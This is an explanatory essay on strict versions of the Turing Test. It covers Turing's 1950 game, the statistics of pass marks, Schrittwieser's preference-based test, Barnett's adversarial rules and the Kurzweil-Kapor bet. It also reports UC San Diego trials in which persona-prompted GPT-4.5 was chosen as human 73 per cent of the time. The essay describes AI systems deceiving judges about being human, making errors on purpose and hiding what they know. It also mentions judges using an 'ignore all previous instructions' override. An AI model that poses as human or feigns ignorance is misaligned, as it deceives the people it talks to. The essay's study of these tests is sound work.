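# The strong Turing Test and the capabilities an AI must have to pass it

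## Turing's test and the settings that make it harder

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, without seeing either, and then has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, and it became the most widely known criterion for machine intelligence.

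A strong Turing Test is any version much stricter than a short chat with an untrained judge. Writers all start from Turing's game but change different parts of it. Some require the AI to give replies that people prefer to those of human experts (the preference version). Others require it to escape detection by informed judges over hours of questioning (the detection version), or to copy one particular person so well that no feasible detector can tell the copy from the original (the copy version).

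### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man and which is the woman by questioning both. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same words. Ideally, they answer by teleprinter, a typewriter connected by wire, so that the interrogator can't identify them by their voices.

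Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), points out that the rate at which a man passes for a woman is therefore the score the machine has to match. Some pages later, Turing changed the setup and gave the woman's part to a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in Turing's paper and concludes that he was varying the conditions of a thought experiment, not laying down a protocol. That would explain why he left so much open, including the number of judges and rounds.

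The judge may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the respondent takes about half a minute to answer 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because "deadly accuracy" would reveal it as a machine. He also conceded that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing called this objection very strong, but thought it could be set aside if a machine could be built to play the game well anyway.

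### The jury of 1952

Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) returned to the test in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion that the BBC broadcast twice that January. The other speakers were the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version of the test, a jury replaces the lone interrogator, and the machine no longer competes directly against a human. The jury judges many times, and sometimes the respondent is a man. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Turing's explanation that without real men, the jurors could say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

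The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the radio scripts, gives more of the rules in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing let the judges ask "anything" and said that their questions, like a barrister's, did not have to be real questions. He allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to appear more like a man.

In Shieber's view, the human rival of 1950 and the repeated verdicts of 1952 both serve to make the judge's choice a real one. However, *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) shows that a score of 50 per cent is a pass when the judge must choose between a machine and a human, but may well be a failure when the judge assesses one respondent at a time. In the first format, if the judge picks the machine as the human with probability p, the judge picks the real human with probability 1 − p, so the two are judged equally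 human only when p is one half. In the second, the two rates can vary separately. If jurors accept the machine as human in 50 per cent of rounds and real people in 75 per cent, the machine has to reach 75 per cent to match them.

### How a prediction became a pass mark

The best-known sentence in the 1950 paper is a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits would be good enough at the game to hold an average judge, after five minutes of questions, to a 70 per cent chance of naming the machine correctly. (That much storage is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times what Turing gives for the Manchester computer of the day.)

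Turing predicted that by about the end of the century, an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Many people later took the remaining 30 per cent as the pass mark, though nothing in his paper makes it one. A machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would still be caught more than twice as often as it escaped, whereas a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Oppy and Dowe's *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed only to make that one prediction.

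The radio discussion is the best evidence that Turing himself distinguished between two levels of difficulty. He forecast fifty years for a machine to fool an average judge three times in ten, but in the discussion he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

The confusion had its worst effect in June 2014. At an event at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced judges that it was human in 10 of 30 conversations. This 33 per cent result made headlines, and an essay published by BBVA OpenMind still describes the event as "when a machine first passed the Turing test".

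The result was not what was claimed, and it is weak evidence even for the forecast. With thirty conversations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the program's true success rate runs from roughly 19 to 51 per cent. Giunti also criticised the format because the judges, who spoke to two respondents in parallel, could answer that both were human or that both were machines. They were therefore giving two separate verdicts rather than making a forced choice. Warwick and Shah, who reported the result, did not say how often the judges recognised the real people as human, which is the figure needed for comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did better still in 2011, both in very small trials.

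Giunti partly defends the 30 per cent figure. It is six tenths of the 50 per cent at which human and machine score equally, so it can be read as a respectable degree of humanness. That seems fair as a measure of how far machines still have to go, but it has mostly lost its interest now that GPT-4.5 has passed 50 per cent in five-minute trials when prompted to adopt a human persona. Without a persona, it scored only 36 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

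### Six settings

Anyone who runs a Turing Test has to decide at least six things, and each decision can make the test easier or harder. The first is who judges. Turing wanted average people, and said in 1952 that they should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, gives two reasons. Turing expected experts to deny that a machine was intelligent as soon as they could predict its behaviour, and he wanted a machine's success to coincide with a change in what the public thinks of machines. These are good reasons if the test is about public opinion but poor ones if it is meant to measure ability, because an untrained judge may never ask the question that would expose the machine. ELIZA, a scripted program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, struck many ordinary users as intelligent. Unlike ELIZA's users, Turing's judges know that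 a machine may be answering, which gives them some protection against being fooled. Stricter versions train the judges or use an adversarial judge, who looks for the questions on which the AI is weakest.

The test's difficulty also depends on the length of the session and the limits on each message. The customary five minutes come from Turing's forecast, and researchers still disagree about whether that is the maximum, as Giunti holds, or the minimum for a serious test. *Human or Not*, an online game from 2023, gave players two minutes, with 100 characters a message and 20 seconds to write each one. Several later trials allowed five minutes and 300 characters a message, which is about fifty words of English, enough for a riddle but far too little for a contract or a proof.

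The communication channel limits what the judge can ask. Turing chose the teleprinter to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The respondents may boast about their looks or strength, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration. If the channel also carries images and sound, the judge can ask them to interpret an X-ray or comment on a singer's phrasing, and so has more ways to identify the machine.

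Another setting is the comparison human, the person or group the AI is set against. "I never could write poetry" is an excellent reply to a request for a sonnet if the machine has to pass for an ordinary person, since most ordinary people would say something similar. The same reply would fail if the machine were compared with a published poet. Goostman's invented boyhood exploited this setting, because judges forgive almost any gap in knowledge in a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language. Of the six settings, this one probably does most to separate the ordinary test from the strong versions, because the machine can plead ignorance whenever the comparison human could.

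The fifth setting is the question that the judge answers. Turing's judge decides which respondent is human, so an instant, correct sum counts against the machine. If the judge instead decides which reply is better, the same sum counts in its favour. The same applies to any skill beyond the human range, so an AI prepared for one kind of test might do badly at the other without any change in what it can do.

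The last setting is the pass mark. Turing first suggested the rate at which men pass for women; later candidates are 50 per cent and the rate at which judges recognise real people. The mark can be either a minimum or a target that the score must stay close to. Giunti's criterion sets a minimum, so a machine passes if judges take it for human at least as often as they take the person for human. But suppose judges pick the machine as the human in 80 per cent of rounds. A second judge who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right 80 per cent of the time. The machine would pass Giunti's test but still be distinguishable from a human. If the aim is that nobody can tell the difference, a machine should fail when its score is far above 50 per cent as well as when it is far below.

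The table gives the usual choices for the three strong versions.

| Setting | Preference version | Detection version | Copy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Someone able to tell good work from bad | An informed person looking for signs of a machine | Any detector, human or program, within a set computing budget |
| Session | As long as the task requires | Hours | As long as the detector's budget allows |
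| Channel | Whatever a chat can carry | Text, sometimes with images and sound | The channel through which the copy must match the person |
| Comparison human | Experts in the task at hand | A person who wants to be recognised as human | One particular person |
| Question | Which reply is better? | Which participant is the AI? | Is this the person or the copy? |
| Pass mark | A set win rate against the experts | Judges do no better than chance | No permitted detector does noticeably better than chance |

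The detection version stays closest to Turing's test, but with a better judge and a longer session. The preference version drops imitation altogether. The copy version compares the AI with one specific person and replaces the judge with a whole class of possible detectors.

### What "strong" has meant

The word "strong" has no agreed meaning in this field, so a claim that a system has passed "the strong Turing Test" can't be assessed without knowing the test's settings. Some writers use the word for a grade of result rather than a stricter test. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a LessWrong post, contains a proposal in which judges read four responses and flag any they believe an AI wrote. The AI passes if judges flag it no more often, within statistical error, than they wrongly flag responses in control panels. The proposal lists a "strong pass" as a second grade of result on the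 same test.

The earliest recorded use of "strong" for Turing's test appears to be from 1956. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reports that John McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote of Turing's "strong criterion" in their collection *Automata Studies*. The report looks sound, since Gonçalves elsewhere quotes more of the sentence, in which McCarthy and Shannon say that "no machines at the present time can even make a start" on satisfying the criterion. Copeland's long extract from the same preface omits that sentence but includes their objection that a machine could satisfy Turing's definition by looking up every reply in a sufficiently large "dictionary", without thinking in any usual sense. So McCarthy and Shannon were describing the ordinary test of 1950, which they called strong because no computer of their time came near passing it, though they doubted that passing it would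 amount to thought.

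## The version decided by preference

On 8 February 2024, Julian Schrittwieser published *The Strong Turing Test* on his blog, Furidamu. In his test, the judge repeatedly picks the better of two replies, one from a human and one from an AI, and the AI tries to be picked as often as possible.

Schrittwieser wanted a test of usefulness because a computer that passes for human, he wrote, "may still not be able to help me accomplish any task". The chatbot Eugene Goostman, for example, could not have helped anyone prepare a tax return.

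Schrittwieser spent ten years at Google DeepMind, mostly working on programs that teach themselves games. Stack Overflow's *Chatting with Google's DeepMind about the future of AI* (2021) introduced him as a staff software engineer who writes Furidamu and helped create MuZero, which mastered chess and Go without being given the rules. His profile on X also lists AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the theorem prover AlphaProof. He moved to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in October 2024, eight months after publishing the test. Researchers rate game-playing programs by how often they beat their opponents, and his test rates conversation in much the same way.

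### How a turn works

In each turn of a session, the judge, whom Schrittwieser calls the investigator, sends one message to both the human and the AI. Each sends back one reply. The judge reads both replies and either chooses one or declares a tie. Before the next turn, both sides learn the judge's choice and see both replies.

Suppose the judge pastes in a lease clause and asks whether the landlord can use it to raise the rent in March. The human, a property lawyer, and the AI both say no and cite the notice period, but the AI also drafts a letter to the landlord. The judge picks the AI because they would otherwise have to write that letter. The lawyer now knows that this judge likes a draft, and will probably supply one next time.

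With this feedback, a session becomes partly a contest in learning what the judge wants. Either side can also borrow from the other. If the AI spots an exception in the lease that the lawyer missed, the lawyer can rely on it from then on. This copying should bring the two sides closer together, so ties should be more common late in a long session than at the start. Since both sides have read everything, the judge can also ask a follow-up question about either reply.

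Neither side gains by seeming human. Schrittwieser calls his version stricter than the original. It is stricter as a test of ability, but if an AI won 95 per cent of the time, a judge could easily identify it by guessing that the better reply came from the AI.

The judge could make these choices knowing who wrote what, but might then favour one side. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build browser games and members of the public vote for the better of two. To guard against bias, it shows the games in random order and hides which agent made which until it has stored the vote. Anyone running Schrittwieser's test could take the same precautions. They would also have to delay the AI's replies, because an answer within seconds would suggest that it came from the AI rather than a lawyer.

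### From choices to a win rate

The score is the share of turns that the AI wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / turns

Schrittwieser counts a system that reaches a win rate of 50 per cent as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one that reaches 95 per cent as artificial superintelligence (ASI). A win is worth one point and a tie half a point. In a session of 40 turns, an AI reaches 50 per cent with 17 wins, 6 ties and 17 losses (17 + 3 = 20 points), and 95 per cent with 37 wins, 2 ties and 1 loss (37 + 1 = 38 points). Other writers define AGI and ASI differently, often without any number.

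Counting a tie as half a win is common practice. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots, does the same, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Other rules can move the score by several points:

| How a tie counts | 17 wins, 6 ties, 17 losses | 37 wins, 2 ties, 1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 50% | 95% |
| A full win | 57.5% | 97.5% |
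| Nothing | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| Left out of the total | 50% | 97.4% |

The full-win rule, which counts a tie as a win, is worth checking for in published results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the headline figure in 2025 combined wins and ties. By that rule, the AI and the human in the first session both score 57.5 per cent, so 50 per cent is a poor sign of parity. Such a figure can't be compared directly with Schrittwieser's marks unless the number of ties is also known.

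A tie can also mean either that both replies were good or that both were useless. Voters in *3D GameDev Arena* can declare both games bad, and each side then gets half a win, as if both were excellent. If the judge in Schrittwieser's test also scores shared failures as ties, an AI can reach 50 per cent by failing whenever the expert fails. If the judge asks only for things that neither side can do, the result will be 40 ties, and the AI will count as an AGI. This fits poorly with a test of usefulness, and the simplest remedy is to report separately how often both replies were useless.

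The win rate also does not measure how much better or worse each reply is. An AI that writes 38 slightly better replies and two disastrous ones scores 95 per cent, even if one of the two recommends a fatal dose.

### How much 40 turns can establish

Forty turns are a small sample. The usual standard error for a proportion p over n turns is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 50 per cent over 40 turns is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 34.5 to 65.5 per cent. The formula assumes that every turn is a win or a loss, and allowing for the six ties narrows the margin from 15.5 points to 14.5. An AI that scores exactly 50 per cent might therefore win anywhere from just over a third to just under two-thirds of turns in the long run.

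A weaker AI can pass by luck. If its true win rate is 40 per cent and there are no ties, it will score 50 per cent or more in about one session in eight. To measure the win rate to within 5 percentage points, an organiser would need about 385 turns.

For a win rate of 95 per cent, the same formula gives an interval from 88 to 102 per cent, but no win rate can exceed 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and found that intervals of this type were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that always stays between 0 and 100 per cent. For 38 points out of 40, treated as 38 wins and 2 losses, the Wilson interval runs from about 83.5 to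 98.6 per cent. An AI whose true win rate was 90 per cent would reach the ASI mark in more than one session in five.

All of these figures assume that the turns are independent, but turns in a conversation aren't. A judge who spends ten turns on the same lease is in effect asking one long question, and the feedback after every turn ties later replies to earlier ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for such links tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage. If the turns in a session were as closely linked, the margin at 50 per cent would grow from 15 points to about 45, and the session would establish almost nothing. Forty separate conversations with different judges would be far better evidence than one conversation of 40 turns.

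### Why 95 per cent is so far above 50

The step from a 50 to a 95 per cent win rate is larger than it looks, because it raises the odds of winning from even to 19 to 1.

Elo ratings express such odds as a number of points. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised them to rate chess players, and only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. In the form now usual for AI systems, a player with expected score p is ahead by

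D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points. At 50 per cent the odds are 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the two sides have the same rating. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64 per cent and a lead of 400 points to odds of 10 to 1. At odds of 19 to 1, the lead is 400 × 1.279, or about 510 points. In chess, that is roughly the distance between one of the best players in the world, rated 2,800, and a strong club player rated 2,290.

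The exact figure depends on the curve behind the ratings. The conversion table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), puts a 95 per cent score at 470 points because it is based on the normal distribution, while the formula above uses the logistic curve. The figure also depends slightly on how ties are treated. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that judges declare a tie whenever the difference between two options is too small to notice. Fitted to 37 wins, 2 ties and 1 loss, the model gives odds of about 22 to 1, or 536 points. Both adjustments are small compared with the sampling error, since the Wilson interval for 38 out of 40 runs from about 280 to 740 points.

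Some benchmarks already place humans on such a scale. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which compares AI systems with human professionals on remote-work projects, sets the human baseline at 1,000 and has a 400-point difference represent odds of 10 to 1. On a scale like this, Schrittwieser's AGI mark would be 1,000 and his ASI mark about 1,510.

An AI can only reach the higher mark of 95 per cent, and earn the ASI label, if the judge asks questions that experts answer imperfectly and notices the imperfections. An expert and a superintelligence should tie on a question like the boiling point of water, and a tie counts as only half a win. Even a flawless AI therefore falls short if more than one message in ten ends in a tie, whether because the question is that easy or because the judge can't tell a good reply from a perfect one.

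### Better than which human?

Schrittwieser describes the lower mark as "better than a human expert", but a win rate of 50 per cent means being equally good. An AI would need at least 26.5 points out of 40 (66 per cent) to show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that it is better. To show that it is about as good, the organiser would have to decide how large a shortfall still counts as equal, then run enough turns to rule out a larger one. Parity seems the more sensible reading because 50 per cent is the only number he gives for that mark.

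"A human expert" is also vague, because an expert in one field may not be an expert in another. If the judge asks about forty subjects and the same cardiologist has to answer throughout, the AI can win most of the turns without matching any specialist in their own field. A variant of the test removes this advantage by putting a panel of experts on the human side, so that someone will know the subject. The AI then has to know about more subjects than any one person could.

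Schrittwieser also writes of "any set of humans", and it isn't clear whether the phrase applies to both marks or only to ASI. A panel can be much harder to beat than any of its members. Suppose nine equally good experts each reply to every message, and the panel submits the reply that the judge would like best. An AI as good as each expert would write the best of the ten replies one time in ten, so it would win 10 per cent of turns against the panel but 50 per cent against any member alone. On the model behind Elo ratings, an AI would have to be a 9 to 1 favourite against each member to win half its turns against the panel, and a 171 to 1 favourite to win 95 per cent.

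If the AGI and ASI thresholds both apply to "any set of humans", an AI needs a win rate of about 90 per cent against individual experts just to count as AGI, and a higher one if the panel has more than nine members. That is close to the 95 per cent it would need to count as ASI against a single expert. Real panels would do worse than this one because their members can't always tell which reply the judge will prefer, but they can also divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes. Anyone who reports a result should state the size of the panel and how it chose its replies.

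Even against single experts, an AI's raw win rate depends on which experts it faces. If an AI beats one tax adviser at odds of 3 to 1, and a second adviser beats the first at the same odds, the Elo model predicts that the AI and the second adviser are equally strong. *3D GameDev Arena* corrects for this by estimating all competitors' strengths together and reporting each one's expected win rate against an average opponent. Schrittwieser's formula has no such correction, so organisers could raise an AI's score by hiring weaker experts.

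### Judges, tasks, time and tools

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose an AI wins 90 per cent of turns about software and 10 per cent of turns about comic verse. If the messages are split evenly between the two, its win rate is 50 per cent and it counts as AGI. Its win rate rises to 70 per cent if three quarters of the messages concern software, and falls to 30 per cent if only a quarter do. An adversarial judge who asked only for comic verse would hold it to 10 per cent. Schrittwieser's complaint that a machine may be unable to help *him* suggests that judges should bring their own tasks. In that case, a programmer and a poet could both run the test properly and disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

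Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. The work might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The AI or a skilled professional does it on a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and the AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

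Ng shares Schrittwieser's motive, and notes that a program in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing Test competition, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He also sets the pass mark at parity. But he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, so the AI that is hopeless at comic verse would fail, whatever its average score. Schrittwieser's test could meet the same standard if it required 50 per cent in each field. With twenty fields and 385 turns in each, that would take 7,700 turns.

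Schrittwieser sets no time limit for a reply, and almost any limit favours one side. In five minutes, an expert who types forty words a minute can write two hundred words, while an AI can write a complete contract. Given a week, the expert can consult the literature and think the problem over, but a session of 40 turns then lasts nine months. Single replies are also too narrow a basis for judging help with a long project, where the judge may care only about the finished product. The several days of continuous work that Ng proposes suit such projects better, although he doesn't explain how to score the work.

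Tools raise a similar difficulty. A statistician without software or an engineer without reference tables is a much weaker opponent than one with their usual tools, so a fair comparison with expert work should allow both. Ng's internet connection also gives the expert access to other chatbots and perhaps to the AI under test. An expert with access to that AI could forward its reply unchanged whenever they had nothing better, and the judge would have to declare a tie. No AI could score much above 50 per cent against such an expert. The ASI mark therefore makes sense only if the humans work without the AI they are competing against.

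## The version decided by detection

In the detection version, the judge tries to tell which participant is the AI, as in Turing's test. The strict forms give the judge hours instead of minutes, and one also requires judges who know how AI systems fail. Most published trials have used students, volunteers or paid online workers as judges and given them far less time.

### Long, informed and adversarial

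Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote one set of strict rules for the Metaculus prediction question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Metaculus is a website that collects and combines forecasts. Under Barnett's rules, a trial can use any format and medium, as long as the participants can communicate in ordinary language.

A trial is long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if all the judges and comparison humans have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges do their best to unmask the AI, the comparison humans do their best to show that they are human, and both groups understand that their job is to make the AI lose.

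Expert comparison humans can help the judge more than ordinary people can. If the judge orders both participants to ignore all previous instructions, an expert will recognise an attempt to override an AI's prompt and can reply in a way that makes the contrast with the AI obvious. Someone who has never seen the trick may be confused, and an AI can easily imitate a confused reply.

The pass mark is much more lenient than the other conditions. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the comparison humans. With five comparison humans, at least half the judges must rate it above at least one of them. The other half can all correctly identify it as the machine, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected if judges guessed at random among the six participants.

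The difficulty of the test therefore depends heavily on the number of comparison humans. With only one, the AI has to seem more human than that person to half the judges, the usual 50 per cent mark. Adding people, up to five, makes the test easier because the AI only has to beat the least convincing of them. In Schrittwieser's test, by contrast, a larger human side makes it harder for the AI to win.

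### The bet for 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass a Turing Test by the end of 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, has bet that none will. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager, and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

Each trial has three judges, three comparison humans and one computer. Every judge interviews each of the four participants by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The participants may invent their life histories. The comparison humans must be strangers to the judges, and no human in the trial may use a computer to enhance their intelligence. On a plain reading, this last rule stops a judge from checking the messages with a program that detects AI writing.

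To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three humans. Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 1, 3 and 3, for a median of 3. If the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 2, the computer meets the second condition even though one judge ranked it least human.

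With only three judges, a computer that fools each judge with a probability of 30 per cent will still fool two or more of them in about 22 per cent of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine the results. Assuming the trials are independent, such a computer would meet the first condition about 52 per cent of the time if one success in three were enough, and 1 per cent of the time if it had to succeed in all three.

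These interviews are as long as Barnett requires, but the judges need not be experts. A committee of three chooses them. Its members are Kurzweil or a representative, Kapor or a representative, and somebody in between. Kapor's side can therefore argue for expert judges but can't insist on them.

### What forecasters expected

In October 2025, the combined forecast of 175 people on Metaculus was that an AI would first pass Barnett's strict test on 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. The forecast date had moved about three months later since February 2025, when it was 7 February 2029.

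Forecasters were more confident that an AI would pass the test in the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, also put that question to Metaculus users, and by October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people was 85 per cent. Their forecast for the strict test implies only a little over 50 per cent by the same deadline. The gap may be partly because the bet does not require expert judges. The bet also has a final session planned for 2029, whereas nobody is obliged to organise the strict test.

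Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less sure. In November 2025, the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a 52 per cent chance of a pass by the end of 2029, and a 55 per cent chance on a second market with the same wording as Barnett's question. All these forecasts are now more than a year old.

### Dennett's unrestricted test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that only an unrestricted Turing Test is of theoretical interest, one in which the judge can raise any subject and pursue it in any way, much like Newman's "no questions barred". An ordinary conversation can turn to almost anything a person knows. A programmer can't prepare a trick for every possible turn, so a machine that copes with a few well-chosen questions could probably have coped with a great many others. This inference fails if the organisers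 limit the conversation to one topic, because the programmer can prepare for that topic.

One of Dennett's examples was PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Other psychiatrists had trouble telling it from real patients, but they asked only the kind of questions a clinician asks. Their professional habits restricted the test as effectively as a rule would have.

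Dennett's argument depends on judges using their freedom to ask anything. Judges in recent trials had that freedom, but most of them made small talk.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The best-known of these trials appears in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the UC San Diego cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025). Judges chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. PNAS published the study a year later as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), with an added trial of 15-minute sessions.

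The participants in the five-minute trials were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as comparison human. The 1,023 games had a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the AI's replies arrived after a short delay so that their speed would not reveal it.

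The researchers gave each language model a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing Test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included the 1960s program ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that received only the basic prompt.

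The table shows how often judges picked each AI as the human.

| AI | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
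| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 per cent with the persona and 38 per cent without it. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent with it and 36 per cent without. The table can't show whether GPT-4o is inherently less humanlike than the newer models, because the researchers never gave it the persona.

The students caught every AI more often than the Prolific workers did, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest students could test each other on things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

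### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, for instance about the other participant's job or day. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his sample dialogue, in only 12 per cent. The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were writing style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent).

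Judges who typed something bizarre, or tried a standard trick for overriding an AI's instructions, identified the human most often. Few judges used these tactics, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether more skilful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Models have learned from the many descriptions of human experiences, such as being in love, on the internet.

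Judges also tended to be right when they took a participant's ignorance as a sign that the participant was human. An AI in this test therefore has to hide what it knows.

These habits matter because a strict test would select judges without them. An expert in the failures of AI would presumably spend little time asking about the weather. But in this sample, the judges' knowledge of language models and their use of chatbots did not reliably predict how often they were right. This is some evidence that familiarity with AI is not enough to make someone a good judge, but it is weak evidence about experts, since regular chatbot users may not have studied how the systems fail.

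### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, responded to the 2025 paper in a blog post, *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He called the bar artificially low and argued that fooling many people some of the time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the paper's fine print made it less convincing.

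The objection about time is the easiest to test, and the researchers ran the 15-minute trial to answer it. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post in which Jones himself says that five minutes "turns out to feel quite short". For the longer trial, the researchers recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

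Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, which is only marginally above chance after correction for multiple tests. They picked LLaMa in 56 per cent. Both models passed, so the earlier result did not depend on a five-minute limit.

The extra time may still have helped the judges. LLaMa had the same persona in both trials, and with judges from the same website its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent. ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Either drop could be due to chance, and the two groups of judges may have differed in other ways. But both scores fell, as Marcus would expect, and 15 minutes is only an eighth of the two hours that Barnett and Kurzweil require.

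Marcus's second objection is that the Turing Test measures human gullibility. This is a serious problem when a judge assesses one respondent at a time and can accept everyone as human. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the best GPT-4 prompt in an earlier trial by Jones and Bergen passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, but real people passed in only 66 per cent. A judge who must choose between two participants can't accept both, so gullibility of this kind can't explain a score of 73 per cent.

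However, if judges don't pay attention and guess, every AI's score moves towards the pass mark of 50 per cent, which could help a weak system reach it. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and it scored well below 50 per cent in every group. But it still won 23 per cent of its five-minute games. If all those wins came from guesswork, judges were guessing in nearly half of the games against it. Some judges, though, picked ELIZA as the human because they took its sarcasm or rudeness as a sign that it couldn't be an AI.

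Marcus also sees the persona as a trick, and says that without it "ChatGPT gets beaten by ELIZA". That is true of GPT-4o, which scored 21 per cent to ELIZA's 23, but GPT-4.5 scored higher than ELIZA even with the basic prompt. The researchers reply that every AI needs some instructions. Without any, a language model would fail by saying that it is one. They add that tricks alone can't be enough, because the AI must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

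It is fair to tell the AI what the game is, because the human players know too. The persona is harder to credit to the model, because the researchers chose it. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

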